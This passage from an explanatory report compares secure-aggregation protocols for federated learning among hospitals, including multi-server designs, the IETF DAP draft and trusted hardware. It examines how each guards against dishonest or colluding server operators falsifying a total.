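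The number of servers needed for decryption involves a trade-off similar to the one for the client threshold. If all five servers had to take part, the updates would stay private even if four colluded, but any one server could block the round by refusing. If only three are needed, the updates stay private even if two servers collude, and the round can finish without two of them.

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the set of malicious servers stays the same throughout, which they admit is a strong assumption. It can be relaxed by having the servers replace their pieces of the decryption key every few rounds. Their protocol also tolerates any number of client dropouts.

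| Design | Servers | Dishonest servers it tolerates | Manipulation its designers claim to detect | What happens when a server cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clover | 3 | 1 | Substitution, including excessive noise | The servers abort |
| Zhou | 2 | 1, without help from clients | Omission after the lists are agreed, substitution | The clients abort |
| SealAgg | 3, with different roles | A malicious server | Substitution | The servers detect it |
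| PRoVeFL | 2 or more | All but 1 | Omission, substitution, insertion | The clients detect it |
| Mario | Any number, ideally odd | Fewer than half | Substitution of the encrypted sum | The majority's result stands |

PRoVeFL and Mario can't be ranked by their reported speeds, because each team used its own test conditions and PRoVeFL's figures are best cases. PRoVeFL's designers report that it runs up to 100 times as fast as Prio, an early system for private statistics, and up to 10 times as fast as Elsa, a two-server protocol from 2023. Nguyen and colleagues measured Mario as 3.4 times as fast as Elsa and 283 times as fast as Prio+, a successor to Prio. Kasyap and colleagues describe the security guarantees of Prio and Elsa as comparable to their own, but according to their own comparison, neither lets clients verify the aggregation, and Prio doesn't withstand malicious servers.

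### What the internet standard promises

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is preparing a protocol that divides aggregation between two servers. It is meant for collecting statistics from large numbers of devices, though a hospital consortium could also use it to add up weekly case counts. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) is draft 20 of the protocol, dated 21 October 2026. The working group has agreed on the text, but it isn't a finished standard yet.

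The protocol, DAP for short, has two aggregators, the Leader and the Helper. A client splits its measurement into two shares, encrypts one for each aggregator, and sends both to the Leader, which can't read or change the Helper's share. A separate specification, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), defines the calculation. Its main scheme for sums and counts is Prio3, in which every report includes a zero-knowledge proof that the measurement is valid. For example, if the task is to time an operation, the proof can show that the reported value lies between 0 and 60 seconds. The aggregators check the proof together without learning the value.

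The draft guarantees privacy if at least one aggregator is honest, but a correct result only if both are. Geoghegan and colleagues write that an aggregator can change the result "by an arbitrary amount", either by announcing a false sum of its shares or by omitting reports. It can also interfere with the validity check on a single report. DAP has no mechanism that would detect the false sum in the two-share example above, where a server announces 69 instead of 75.

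DAP's use of the word "verifiability" could easily mislead a buyer. Verifiability, which earlier drafts called robustness, is one of the protocol's two security goals. It means that the aggregators can reject invalid measurements, such as a malicious client's claim to have waited a million seconds. It doesn't let anyone verify what the aggregators did, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a "verifiable" aggregation protocol that doesn't protect the hospitals against a false total.

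Geoghegan and colleagues warn that deployments are also susceptible to floods of fake reports from invented clients, especially if the Leader creates them. Client authentication is optional because many apps don't require users to log in. The Helper never communicates directly with clients, so even where clients have accounts, each report would have to carry a credential that the Helper can check itself. In one of the protocol's modes, the Leader also chooses almost freely which reports go into a total. DAP limits double counting by having both aggregators store the random identifier of every report and reject repeats.

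These limits are typical of the Prio family. Kasyap and colleagues note that Prio and Prio+ weren't built to withstand adversarial servers, and Nguyen and colleagues likewise describe them as robust only if the servers follow the protocol. That is reasonable for many uses. A company that collects usage statistics about its own software has little reason to falsify them, and its users mainly need to know that it can't read their individual reports. The hospitals, however, rely on the total, so they would have to trust both operators to compute it correctly.

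### Sealed hardware in place of a server

A trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a processor that zkFL-Health relies on, can replace a second server. Zhou compares the two-server scheme with OPSA, an earlier system in which such an environment does roughly the verification server's job. In OPSA, the environment's work doesn't grow with the size of the model, and with 1,000 clients it took 136 or 228 milliseconds, depending on the version. OPSA's clients needed at least 144 milliseconds, compared with 18 in Zhou's scheme. The comparison is only rough because Zhou didn't have the hardware and took OPSA's figures from the OPSA paper.

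The advantage is organisational, because the consortium doesn't have to find a second operator or worry about whether the two are secretly cooperating. Instead it has to trust the hardware and its manufacturer, as with zkFL-Health. Xu and colleagues chose three servers for Clover partly to avoid this, since the closest earlier system depended on Intel's SGX hardware. Zhou adds that such hardware isn't always available.

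The hospitals also have to trust the program inside. Attestation shows them a fingerprint of the running software, but the fingerprint is useful only if somebody has examined that software and found that it adds correctly. If the operator must publish every version of the program in a public log that nobody can edit, and the hospitals refuse to send updates to any version that isn't listed, the operator can't secretly run a different program for one hospital or one round. Outside experts can also examine a version later.

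Neither the hardware nor a log of programs can show that an update arrived. The operator still controls the network connection to the sealed part and could hold back D's message. To catch this, the hospitals would also need a record of submissions, like the one Rizzini and colleagues propose.

### When separate servers aren't independent

Every design with several servers depends on a limit to how many of them collude, so three servers run by one operator protect against that operator no better than a single server would. If one company runs both servers in the two-share example, an administrator can add 62 to 45 and read D's value, 7. In Clover, if one company ran servers 1 and 2, it could change both copies of the second share, and all three hashes would match even though the total was false.

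Separate companies may also depend on the same supplier. Geoghegan and colleagues give the example of two aggregators that store their shares unencrypted with the same cloud service, whose operator could put the shares back together. They recommend that aggregators avoid common dependencies that would let a single vendor do this. Their concern is privacy, but a supplier that can alter both aggregators' stored shares might also be able to falsify the total.

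Zhou suggests using two cloud providers, two distinct administrative bodies, or servers in different regions or countries, and relies on conflicting interests and legal contracts to prevent collusion. Separating servers by location helps only if their operators also differ, because a single provider can have data centres in two countries. Collusion can be punished under a contract only after someone discovers it, and two operators that agree on a false total may leave no trace in the protocol.

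None of these designs can technically enforce the operators' independence. DAP at least lets the app show its user the task's settings before sending anything, and it binds the client's encrypted report to those settings so that an aggregator can't process it under different ones. Geoghegan and colleagues intend this partly to let users decide whether they trust the aggregators. A hospital's security lead can judge that far better than a phone user can, by asking who holds the administrator accounts, where backups are stored, and whether the two operators share an owner or a subcontractor.

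The hospitals could also run the servers themselves, since competing institutions have some reason to watch each other. This rules out some designs, such as Zhou's, because a hospital running a server would also be a client and would know the secret numbers behind the tags. It could then falsify the total and still pass the check. Mario's assumptions fit better, because they allow malicious servers to control clients as long as at least two clients are honest. If each of the five hospitals ran one server, the total would stay correct even if two of them conspired. But all five would have to keep a server running reliably, which is a lot to ask of a small hospital that joined the federation to avoid building its own model.
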